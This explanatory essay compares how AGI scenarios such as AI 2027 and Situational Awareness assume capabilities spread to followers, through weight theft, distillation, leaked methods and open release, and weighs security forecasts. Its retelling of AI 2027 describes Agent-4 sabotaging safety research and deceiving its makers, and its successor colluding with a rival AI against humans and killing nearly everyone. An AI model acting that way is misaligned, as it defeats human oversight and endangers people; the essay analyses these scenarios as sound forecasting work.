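# How AGI scenarios assume frontier AI capabilities reach followers

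## By what routes can a follower obtain frontier capabilities?

An AGI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, might arrive and what might happen next. Researchers, companies and think tanks have published a number of them since 2024. Most start with one company or country in the lead, so the writers have to explain how others get the same capabilities. Much of the later story depends on that explanation, including how long the leader can pause to check that its systems are safe, whether spies or chip export controls matter, and how many parties end up with very powerful AI.

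### Models, compute and leads

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training rather than from rules that somebody typed in. Training means feeding the program huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. The scenarios concern general-purpose AI, a term the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering expert questions in science.

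A model's weights are its learned numbers, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's consent. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month forecast about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, the weights of one 2027 model take up about 3 terabytes, which would fit on an external hard drive. Most users don't have access to the weights and instead use the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection for sending requests to the developer's servers and getting answers back.

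Compute is the computing power available for training models, running experiments and running the finished product for users. In practice, it comes from very large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the AI Futures Project. Talent, data and better algorithms also matter, but only where there is enough compute to use them, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of the Claude models.

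The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not they are on sale. A follower is a developer or country whose best system is less capable than the leader's. The lead is the number of calendar months since the leader first had a system as capable as the follower's best system is now. If a follower's best model in December matches what the leader had in June, the lead is six months. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander put the gap between the closed frontier and the best model whose weights anyone can download at about six months.

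Such figures need some care. Outsiders can only compare the models they have access to, and a leader may keep its best system in-house for months, so a public estimate can understate the lead. Months also stop being a steady unit once AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project tracks this with an AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of times faster that algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week yields what used to take a week and a half. At 3, a six-month lead contains eighteen months of ordinary algorithmic research, and a follower of the same size without such help would need about that long to cover the same ground. (The multiplier leaves out gains from simply using more compute, which the group reckons at about half of current progress.)

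### Five channels

Scenario writers draw on five channels, or routes by which capability passes from the leader to a follower. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. In weight theft, a follower obtains a model's weights without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Leaks and job changes spread algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. Independent replication means reaching a capability through one's own research, data and compute.

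A one-off transfer, in the table below, is a single copy that begins to age at once. A continuing transfer keeps bringing new material.

| Channel | What moves | What the follower must still supply | One-off or continuing | Would the leader notice? | Can the leader stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A finished model | Compute to run it, skill to adapt it | One-off with each release | Yes, it is public | Its own releases, until the day of publication; a rival's, no |
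| Weight theft | A finished model, perhaps an unreleased one | Hackers or insiders; compute and engineers to run the model | One-off | Probably, though perhaps too late | Only with defences that hold against the thief, who may be a state |
| Distillation | Part of a model's behaviour | A model of its own to train, compute, and access to the leader's model | Continuing, while access lasts | In part: heavy use leaves traces, but false accounts hide the user | It can limit the flow; ending it may mean taking the model off sale |
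| Leaked methods and moving staff | A recipe | Compute, data and engineers for its own training run | Continuing | Seldom | It can slow the flow, at a cost to its own research |
| Independent replication | Nothing, beyond the knowledge that the thing can be done | Everything | Continuing | Only once the follower shows results | No, though governments can restrict the follower's chips |

The effect of open release depends largely on who is releasing. Microsoft (2026), in a letter arguing against a ban on open weights, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the developer need not be the leader. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs, which it places at least several months behind the American ones, often publish their weights, though it thinks they have begun to keep their best models back. A release by a lab behind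 the frontier gives everyone further behind access to more capable models, but it doesn't bring that lab closer to the frontier, and the leader has no control over the release.

Protecting model weights from theft is a very different task from preventing methods from leaking. The weights are a large file, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for this task. A company at SL1 can hold off amateurs, and one at SL5 could withstand the top-priority operations of the strongest states. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins 2026 at SL2, which is typical of a fast-growing technology firm of about 3,000 people.

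*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways of obtaining a company's methods. Methods are found in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, so a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The paper therefore proposes a separate five-level security scale for methods, and a company might sensibly be at a lower level on it than on the scale for weights. The top two levels would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, which few research organisations would accept readily. Anyone who obtains the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

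A follower can distill only models it can query. A company can prevent distillation of its newest model by keeping it in-house, but it gives up the revenue from selling access. A spy or departing employee can still take weights or methods before release. Anthropic describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers. A lab can also use such accounts to have a rival's model write its experiment code. This speeds up the lab's work without copying the model's behaviour into its own system, so it counts as replication with outside help.

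Every channel in the table requires compute, even if only to run a finished model. Smuggled chips do not count as a sixth channel because they transfer no capability from the leader, but they determine how much a follower can do with the capabilities it obtains. Anthropic similarly argues that tighter chip controls would also hamper distillation, because a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

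A follower could try to develop frontier capabilities independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a follower with an eighth of the compute that the leader spent on a model could match that model two years later. But this calculation overstates what a follower could do alone, because the savings come from better algorithms, which the follower must invent, read in a published paper or hear about from someone inside. The trend therefore does not separate replication from leakage, and it ends in 2023. In an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, holds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

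### The main scenarios and their channels

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasizes leaked methods most in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that nearly all progress on frontier algorithms now happens inside the labs, in a passage that the critique *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* quotes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* centers on a theft of weights, alongside a slow, steady theft of methods. Anthropic attributes how closely Chinese labs trail to distillation and evasion of chip controls. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), methods spread because the United States and China agree that developers must publish them. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes open release among the nine conditions used to build them.

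### Three kinds of scenario

These texts do different jobs, and the same channel means something different in each.

*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated "goal is predictive accuracy", and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Any route it gives a follower to frontier capabilities is therefore a claim about what will probably happen, and events can count for or against it. Because the forecast is told as a story with a single path, a theft in it is the authors' best guess at one step, given all the steps before it. The authors later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

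The AI Futures Project calls *Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. In the same source, Kokotajlo explains that one of the plan's four principles is to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Because diffusion is a goal of the plan, evidence that companies hoard their methods today does not count against it. Evidence that no government would sign, or that published methods would mostly help secret projects, would count strongly against it.

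Parts of *Plan A* should still be judged as forecasts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story simply assumes America makes wise choices, but its rivals must behave believably. China in the story may therefore hide chips and cheat. *Plan A* estimates that 1.5 percent of existing chips could escape inspection, and that a covert project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Both estimates are predictions and could be wrong.

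Anthropic's paper is a policy argument in scenario form. In one version of 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and in the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, depending on whether American policymakers act. That purpose shapes the choice of channels, since a legislature can punish distillation and chip smuggling but not independent invention. Anthropic also sells the models it wants to protect, but it runs one of the services that distillers would use and can see traffic that outsiders cannot. Its claims about whether distillation takes place should therefore carry more weight than its claims about how many months of the gap distillation explains. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the China-focused newsletter ChinAI, is harsher and treats the paper as confident assertion without enough fact behind it.

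The Centre for Future Generations does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. It describes its scenarios as "not predictive" and uses them to try out policies. The team began with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions and used judgement to narrow them down. One condition is whether the public can download the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, some fifty times GPT-4's total. The Centre kept public release only in combination with large-scale misuse, because it considered harmless open release plausible but less useful to policymakers. How often a channel appears in such a set therefore does not indicate how likely it is.

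### Testing for the decisive channel

A scenario can mention a channel without depending on it. The decisive channel is the one whose removal would change the ending if the rest of the story stayed the same, including the dates, each side's compute, the state of security and the politics. The ending has to be something definite, such as the size of the lead in 2028 or whether a treaty survives to 2040.

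In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project in which to use them. The thefts are therefore not decisive, and removing them would change nothing later in the scenario.

Removing one channel at a time gives a misleading answer when several channels can substitute for one another. In the second of Anthropic's two worlds, Chinese labs stay close through distillation, chips in overseas data centres, weak enforcement of controls on chipmaking equipment, looser rules on chip sales, and the use of American models in their own research. If any one of these were removed, the others might still keep the gap to a few months, so each would look dispensable on its own. To see their effect, one has to remove them in groups.

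In this test, the follower also cannot switch to another channel. A real intelligence agency that failed to steal a model would try something else, perhaps recruiting the people who built it, but the follower in the edited story cannot. The test therefore measures how heavily a writer relied on a channel. Finding out how much the real world depends on that channel requires evidence from outside the scenario.

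## Why does AI 2027 turn on stolen weights?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds its Agent models mainly to speed up its own AI research, so anyone who steals the latest model's weights gains a research workforce. In early 2025, the worst security risk to OpenBrain was a leak of algorithmic secrets. By early 2026, a thief with Agent-1's weights could speed up its own research by nearly 50 percent. A follower without such a model has weaker products and also discovers new methods more slowly, so it tends to fall further behind. One successful theft can close much of that gap overnight.

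### How the gap shrinks from six months to two

In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, which AI 2027 calls DeepCent, trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best. A footnote puts China's compute at the equivalent of 3 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), twice the total a year earlier.

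The Chinese leadership responds by having AI companies share data, methods and chips in a collective under DeepCent, which soon controls almost half of the country's AI compute. Over 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. None of this gives DeepCent better models, so the intelligence agencies also plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they can do this, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leadership can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's defences becoming too strong.

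In AI 2027, China waits for a better model to steal. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, while the latest Agent-1 only doubled it. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, so rivals can't distill it. In February the company shows the model to the American government, and the White House adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but they come too late. OpenBrain's security is at about SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer, and the company alerts the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

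The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is now in the guarded zone, which has no outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

DeepCent still has to get the stolen model running on chips that are weaker on average, of many different types and hard to link together. In AI 2027, Agent-2 itself does much of the engineering, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, though it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power.

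From then on, the stolen copy becomes outdated. OpenBrain moves to Agent-3 in March, and its AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 4 that month to 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent, building on Agent-2, reaches 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain, which matches the lag given in the story. DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, and AI 2027 attributes this mainly to compute. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies combined have 70 percent.

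DeepCent is also losing its other sources of help. American security services catch its last spy at OpenBrain, who had passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and new export restrictions make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. Chinese officials discuss a second theft, perhaps by physically entering a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about arms control, without success.

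### The October vote

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team begins to suspect that Agent-4, its newest model, is working against the company. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind".

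A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee hears that OpenBrain may lose its lead to China if it pauses alone. It also hears that to pause without losing the lead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or agree a treaty at very short notice. Nobody on the committee can settle whether Agent-4 is dangerous, so much of the argument depends on the size of OpenBrain's lead. The scenario splits here into two branches, with the committee voting 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

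In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the people meant to oversee it. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader now fears both American power and his own country's AI, and he offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. In October OpenBrain's lead was too short to allow a pause, but its leaders now tell the President that there is no reason to stop while they are winning. DeepCent's AI keeps developing too, and in 2028 it secretly agrees with Agent-5 to work against the humans on both sides. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

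In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow development. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its whole lead because of the switch.

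OpenBrain regains its lead by February 2028 because it gets more compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share, and its multiplier reaches 200 against DeepCent's 150. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a safety method that seems likely to work and carries on.

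*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, puts China about six months behind until the theft. Without the theft, OpenBrain would probably have led by at least six months in October, because its faster research and larger stock of chips were widening the gap. The safety team's evidence would have been just as weak, but the main argument for ignoring it would have been much weaker. OpenBrain would probably have stayed ahead even after the slowdown, and the President would have had less reason to shut down its American rivals.

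Even without the theft, the committee might have voted to carry on, because OpenBrain also has American competitors close behind and its leaders want to believe they have fixed the problem. But *AI 2027* makes the vote 6–4, so one member changing sides would have tied it. Theft of weights is therefore the decisive channel in the scenario, more clearly in the slowdown ending than in the race ending.

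*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a hostile critique, makes a related complaint. It calls the arms race with a Chinese company the scenario's "primary driving plot and conflict" and objects that only American AI ever has a chance of sharing human goals, which makes safety equivalent to American victory. It is right about the arms race, which stays close because of the theft. That doesn't necessarily mean the story was bent to produce a close race. *AI 2027* says its writers worked forward one period at a time, scrapping the story and starting again, with no particular ending in mind. They finished the race ending first and later wrote the other from roughly the same starting point. The theft could be their honest best guess even though the whole plot depends on it.

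### What the security forecast assumes

Dean adapts the security levels that Nevo and colleagues defined for RAND, with separate scales for weights and algorithmic secrets. A company has a given weights security level if it would have a 95 percent chance of stopping attackers of the matching class from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. The classes differ in money, time and staff.

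| Level | Attackers the company must be able to stop | What those attackers have | When Dean expects the leading US company to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days | Before the forecast begins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on low-priority jobs | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Before the forecast begins |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 experienced people | 2026 |
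| SL4 | State-backed groups on standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Early 2027, after the theft |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | Late 2027 |

A company that would stop a state-backed group nine times out of ten still falls short of the 95 percent threshold for SL4. China's chance of success in a single attempt against OpenBrain, which is at SL3, could therefore be anywhere from slight to almost certain. The theft in the story is consistent with SL3, but SL3 does not imply it, so AI 2027 had to rely on judgement for the odds.

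A thief has to move the whole file within the two-month limit, so the same defences earn a higher rating when the model is bigger. Dean assumes that frontier models grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as automated research finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

His dates depend mostly on the companies' incentives. He assumes that in December 2024 around 1,000 employees of the leading American companies could interact with weights in their daily research, which makes insider theft hard to prevent and keeps the companies at SL2. He thinks an established technology company such as Google might already be at SL3. During 2025, companies gain more from letting their researchers work freely than from locking the weights away. In 2026, the models begin to speed up AI research, a lead begins to compound, and companies move to SL3, mainly by restricting the fast connections out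 of their data centres. After the theft, the government gets involved and OpenBrain moves to SL4.

Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. He expects China to get there a few months before the United States. China has already centralised its AI work, which gives it a head start on state-backed security. It also worries more about American sabotage, and its main site is a single zone, while American data centres are spread across the country.

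The forecast draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that current security is far from stopping a state. Respondents also tended to agree that companies would need government help to reach SL5, with some consensus that reaching it would take top-priority help and more than six months.

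These polls give the story only limited support. People who attend such workshops have probably thought harder than most about theft, but they may also have come because they were already worried. The question covered any theft before 2030, so the answers don't favour February 2027 over, say, the summer of 2029. "More than six months" is as consistent with five years as with Dean's 12 months. The forecast isn't an independent check on the plot either. An AI 2027 author has since explained online that the team wrote the story and its supplements side by side, and that the security work changed little but confirmed that a theft was likely.

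The 12-month estimate is the most optimistic part of the forecast. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* is a February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team. A summary posted with it puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, along with massive investment. Both estimates could be right if AI systems did most of the security engineering, and Dean assumes AI with superhuman hacking skills in 2027. His estimate then depends on the same rapid progress as the rest of the scenario. Reaching SL5 would take longer if most of the time went on new buildings, hardware or vetting people, because faster software engineering helps little with those.

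### Would China steal only once?

After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly, so it keeps some links open and adds extra monitoring and encryption to them. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and with less bandwidth a similar theft would take more than three months, which is enough for SL4 under Dean's definition. OpenBrain reaches that level partly by making theft slow, without necessarily keeping intruders out. According to AI 2027, a top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies would probably at least see the preparations.

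One of AI 2027's authors has said in an online discussion that stopping at one theft was a toss-up, and that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. He remembered two main reasons for the choice. OpenBrain and the American security agencies could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would have gained too little from a second theft for it to be worthwhile.

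Slow preparation is a better reason against a theft than the size of the gain. If an operation took three months to plan, OpenBrain would have replaced the target model by the time it was ready. A gain of two or three months is larger than it sounds, because at a multiplier of 25 it equals several years of ordinary algorithmic research, and Chinese officials in the story think that small differences in capability now decide military strength.

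Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who commented on the scenario before its release, agreed that time limits the number of thefts. The story has only three main models before OpenBrain gets strong security in December 2027, and an operation that takes a month or more can happen only a few times in that period. But he now expects that China would have stolen at least part of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights of one of them. He has become less confident in limits on outgoing data because developers have moved toward smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks). If much of a model's value lies in that training, a thief might be able to capture it without taking the whole file. He also thinks thieves could compress a stolen model more than the forecast allows.

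Dean's own assumption about size also supports this. If frontier models shrink after early 2027, limits on outgoing data will protect each generation less than the last, just as OpenBrain is building its most important models. The rest of its security would have to improve fast enough to compensate. Another objection is that a model serving paying customers sits in many data centres with internet connections, and a company can't isolate those without giving up most of its income. OpenBrain avoids part of this problem by keeping Agent-2 and Agent-3 for internal use, though it releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027.

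The idea that attackers get only one chance also depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft, which it does at once in the story. Dean is more cautious and expects the American government to find out within a month. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, concedes that attackers might get only one chance but says he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. He adds that a company could recognise its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it. DeepCent does neither, and runs Agent-2 inside a sealed zone where nobody at OpenBrain could examine it. Chinese spies in the story have also worked undetected at OpenBrain for years, so an unnoticed theft is possible, and it would leave OpenBrain at SL3 with no reason to hurry.

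If China had also stolen Agent-3 in the summer, the gap would probably be nearer to weeks than to two months, and the committee arguing in October would have almost no lead to protect or use up. If China stole Agent-4, DeepCent would have a copy of a model that was already deceiving its makers.

### The public record to December 2026

*AI 2027* sets the theft in February 2027, which is still in the future. No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This lack of confirmation is some evidence against a forecast of many early thefts, but little evidence against this one. A victim may not know that its weights were stolen, or may tell only its government, as OpenBrain does at first in the story.

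Companies rarely describe their security in RAND's terms, which makes Dean's dates hard to check. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for the weights of Claude Opus 4, which it described as a defence mainly against attackers other than states. That is roughly what SL3 requires. If Anthropic met its own standard, it reached that level somewhat earlier than Dean expected, since he had the leading American companies at SL2 until 2026. But the company's claim is self-reported, and its standard doesn't use his 95 percent threshold or his two-month limit. Protection against a determined state, which is what matters for the theft of Agent-2, is much more expensive.

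AI hacking could also undermine the security levels themselves. The AI Futures Project forecast that Agent-1, in early 2026, would score 85 percent on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, and would match a top professional team on tasks that take that team four hours. A year later in the scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Dean cautions that the competition problems are significantly easier than the average real hacking task.

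But RAND classifies attackers by how much they can spend and how many experts they can hire. If AI models could cheaply do part of the work of an expert team, a criminal gang with $1 million could attempt operations that used to need a state, and a company could drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing any of its defences.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems. Dean expects them to do this, which is much of why he thinks a company could reach SL5 in a year. But defenders have to find and close every way in, because an attacker needs only one, and they have to do it while their researchers are still using the network. A company that began 2027 at SL3 would be doing that work with its most valuable model already on its servers, which is OpenBrain's position when it loses Agent-2.

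## How much do leaked methods and moving staff matter?

After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain limits outgoing data, but this does nothing to protect the methods behind its models, because researchers carry those in their heads. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that leaked methods were a more urgent danger than stolen weights.

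### Why Aschenbrenner puts methods before weights

Aschenbrenner's reasons are mostly about timing. He thought that weights become worth stealing once the model is powerful, and that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe that produced them. But the labs were already working on the methods that AGI would need, so he thought methods needed the strongest protection years before weights did. He still wanted work on weight security to start at once, because he expected it to take years. He warned that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

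He estimates that having the methods is equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. He starts from the trend that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report almost the same rate, with the compute halving every eight months. Over the three or four years he expected before AGI, the savings compound to a factor of 30 to 100. He also counts "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model make fuller use of abilities it already has. He thinks export controls on Nvidia chips raise compute costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, and he complains that American labs are leaking methods worth about as much.

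He also thinks that no amount of compute can replace some methods. Labs were running out of text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall, and he expected them to get past it with new techniques such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that models write). A follower without those techniques couldn't get past the data wall, however many chips it had. He therefore says that a failure to protect methods is probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

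Aschenbrenner's historical example is the wartime atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the physicist Leo Szilard talked him out of publishing the result. The next year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, got the same measurement wrong. The Germans had no published figure to check against, so they rejected graphite and pursued heavy water, a choice he says doomed their project.

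The range of 10 to 100 probably overstates what a thief would gain. It counts everything the leader discovers in three or four years, but a follower also makes its own discoveries and reads what others publish. If algorithms improve 100-fold in four years and the follower moves at half that pace, measured in orders of magnitude, it gains tenfold by itself and lacks the other tenfold. At nine-tenths of the leader's pace, it would lack a factor of only about 1.6. Aschenbrenner's high estimate of the value of secrets therefore depends on his belief that American labs would be years ahead by default. The data wall argument depends less on that lead, but only if the follower couldn't work out the missing technique for itself.

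### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants secrecy mainly because it would give the United States more time. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe. Developers could spend an extra six months on alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and governments could respond to new weapons. With a lead of one to two months, he expects a breakneck arms race with no room for safety. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same problem in October, when it argues about whether a two-month lead is long enough to stop.

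In his worst case, though, China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI much faster than people could. Even if China had been far behind, it runs copies of the model to start its own explosion, and the American lead disappears. Because a lead of a few months might then decide military superiority, he expects China to skip safety precautions and the United States to feel it has to race as well.

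*AI 2027* describes almost exactly this theft, but with a milder result. DeepCent stays two months behind because it has half of OpenBrain's compute and its copy goes out of date. For the lead to vanish, China would probably need comparable compute too. Aschenbrenner thinks China might get it, since he expects China could build a 100-gigawatt data centre much more easily than the United States could.

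The worst case complicates his advice to guard methods first, because in his scenario a leader that kept every method secret could still lose its whole lead in one theft of weights. Perfect protection for the weights would not be enough either, since the leader could lose its lead gradually through leaked methods. He ranks methods first because he thinks they are leaking already.

Some people object that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that a nation is better off keeping the benefit of research at 90 percent of full speed than losing the whole benefit to theft. He accepts that a single company might disagree, since it would be delayed while its competitors were not, so he wants every lab to accept the same friction. He also expects the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thinks that labs that tighten security gradually will lose less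 time than labs that have to do it all at once.

On his numbers, slowing research to improve security looks worthwhile. Research that runs 10 percent slower for two years sets the leader back about two and a half months, a small loss if it extends a two-month lead to a year. But the 10 percent is an illustration, and he gives no evidence for it. The measures he wants for AGI include work in windowless secure rooms, rigid limits on who knows what, constant monitoring of staff and less freedom to leave. If those halved the speed of research, two years of them would set the leader back a full year and use up the lead they were supposed to protect. The measures also have to work, and the answer compares perfect secrecy with total loss. A lab that gave up 10 percent of its speed and still leaked half its methods would benefit much less.

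Another objection is that leaks don't matter much if the United States stays slightly ahead. He replies that China may build more data centres and be less cautious, so it could win even if a stolen model only brought it level. He adds that Russia, Iran and North Korea can also steal, and that a narrow American win would still leave them with very dangerous systems.

### People as a channel

In 2024, by Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people across the American labs could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He added that employees talked at parties in San Francisco, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to move. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model, offering a very senior rank, but he did not describe anyone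 accepting.

He thinks labs can protect their secrets because only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though people told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's edge. The comparison is encouraging, but a trading firm doesn't need thousands of engineers to build and run its product, and AI labs share much more of their research culture with universities.

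Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* defines levels of secrets security using the same five classes of attacker as his levels for weights. He imagines ranking all of a company's new technical information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. The company reaches a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of keeping the matching attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of that (about 170 English words of plain text).

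Dean writes that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures, 1 kilobyte a month against 2 terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. The larger gap strengthens his argument, because limits on outgoing data can't stop the theft of something small enough to memorise. Dean thinks a fairly amateur thief could succeed, perhaps with a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a well-targeted phishing email, and he expects no serious improvement in security at American companies through 2026.

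He then estimates how many people at the leading American company have access to the best recent methods, and how many of them are leaking to China as spies or under pressure. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures by arithmetic, if each employee is an independent risk.

| Period | People with access | Share leaking | Expected number leaking | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
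| 2024 | About 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| 2026 | About 2,000 | 1% | 20 | Almost certain |
| 2027, after a first cut | 200 | 1%, if the 2026 rate persists | 2 | 87% |
| End of 2027 | 100 | 1%, if the 2026 rate persists | 1 | 63% |

In Dean's scenario, one Chinese spy stays in place until August 2027 and loses access when the company cuts the group to 100. The table suggests that ending up with no leakers would take some luck or much better vetting. For a 95 percent chance that none of the 100 is leaking, the share of people who leak would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, a twentieth of the peak he assumes. He expects the company to reach the highest secrets level only in 2028, with researchers moved to isolated sites and superhuman AI doing the surveillance.

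The 0.5 percent starting rate is roughly the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. One project from eighty years ago is weak evidence for a precise figure. The rate may be too low because historians can count only the spies they know about, or too high because the strong sympathy some wartime scientists felt for the Soviet Union may have no modern equivalent.

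Dean's cuts also depend on automation. The company can restrict access to 200 people because AI systems are doing most of the research by then, so fewer people need to know how it is done. A lab in 2024 or 2025 would have had to slow its own work to make the same cut. This may explain why Aschenbrenner's advice to restrict secrets to dozens of people appealed more as national policy than as a business decision.

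His count also leaves out people who resign. California, where several of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so an engineer can legally join a competitor, although taking documents is a crime and using the old employer's secrets can bring a lawsuit. A recruit's knowledge begins to go out of date on the day they leave, whereas a spy who stays in the job can pass on new methods every month. Followers can keep hiring, though, and a researcher who returns home after years abroad may also bring more durable knowledge, including which experiments failed and aren't worth repeating, the kind of knowledge Bothe lacked.

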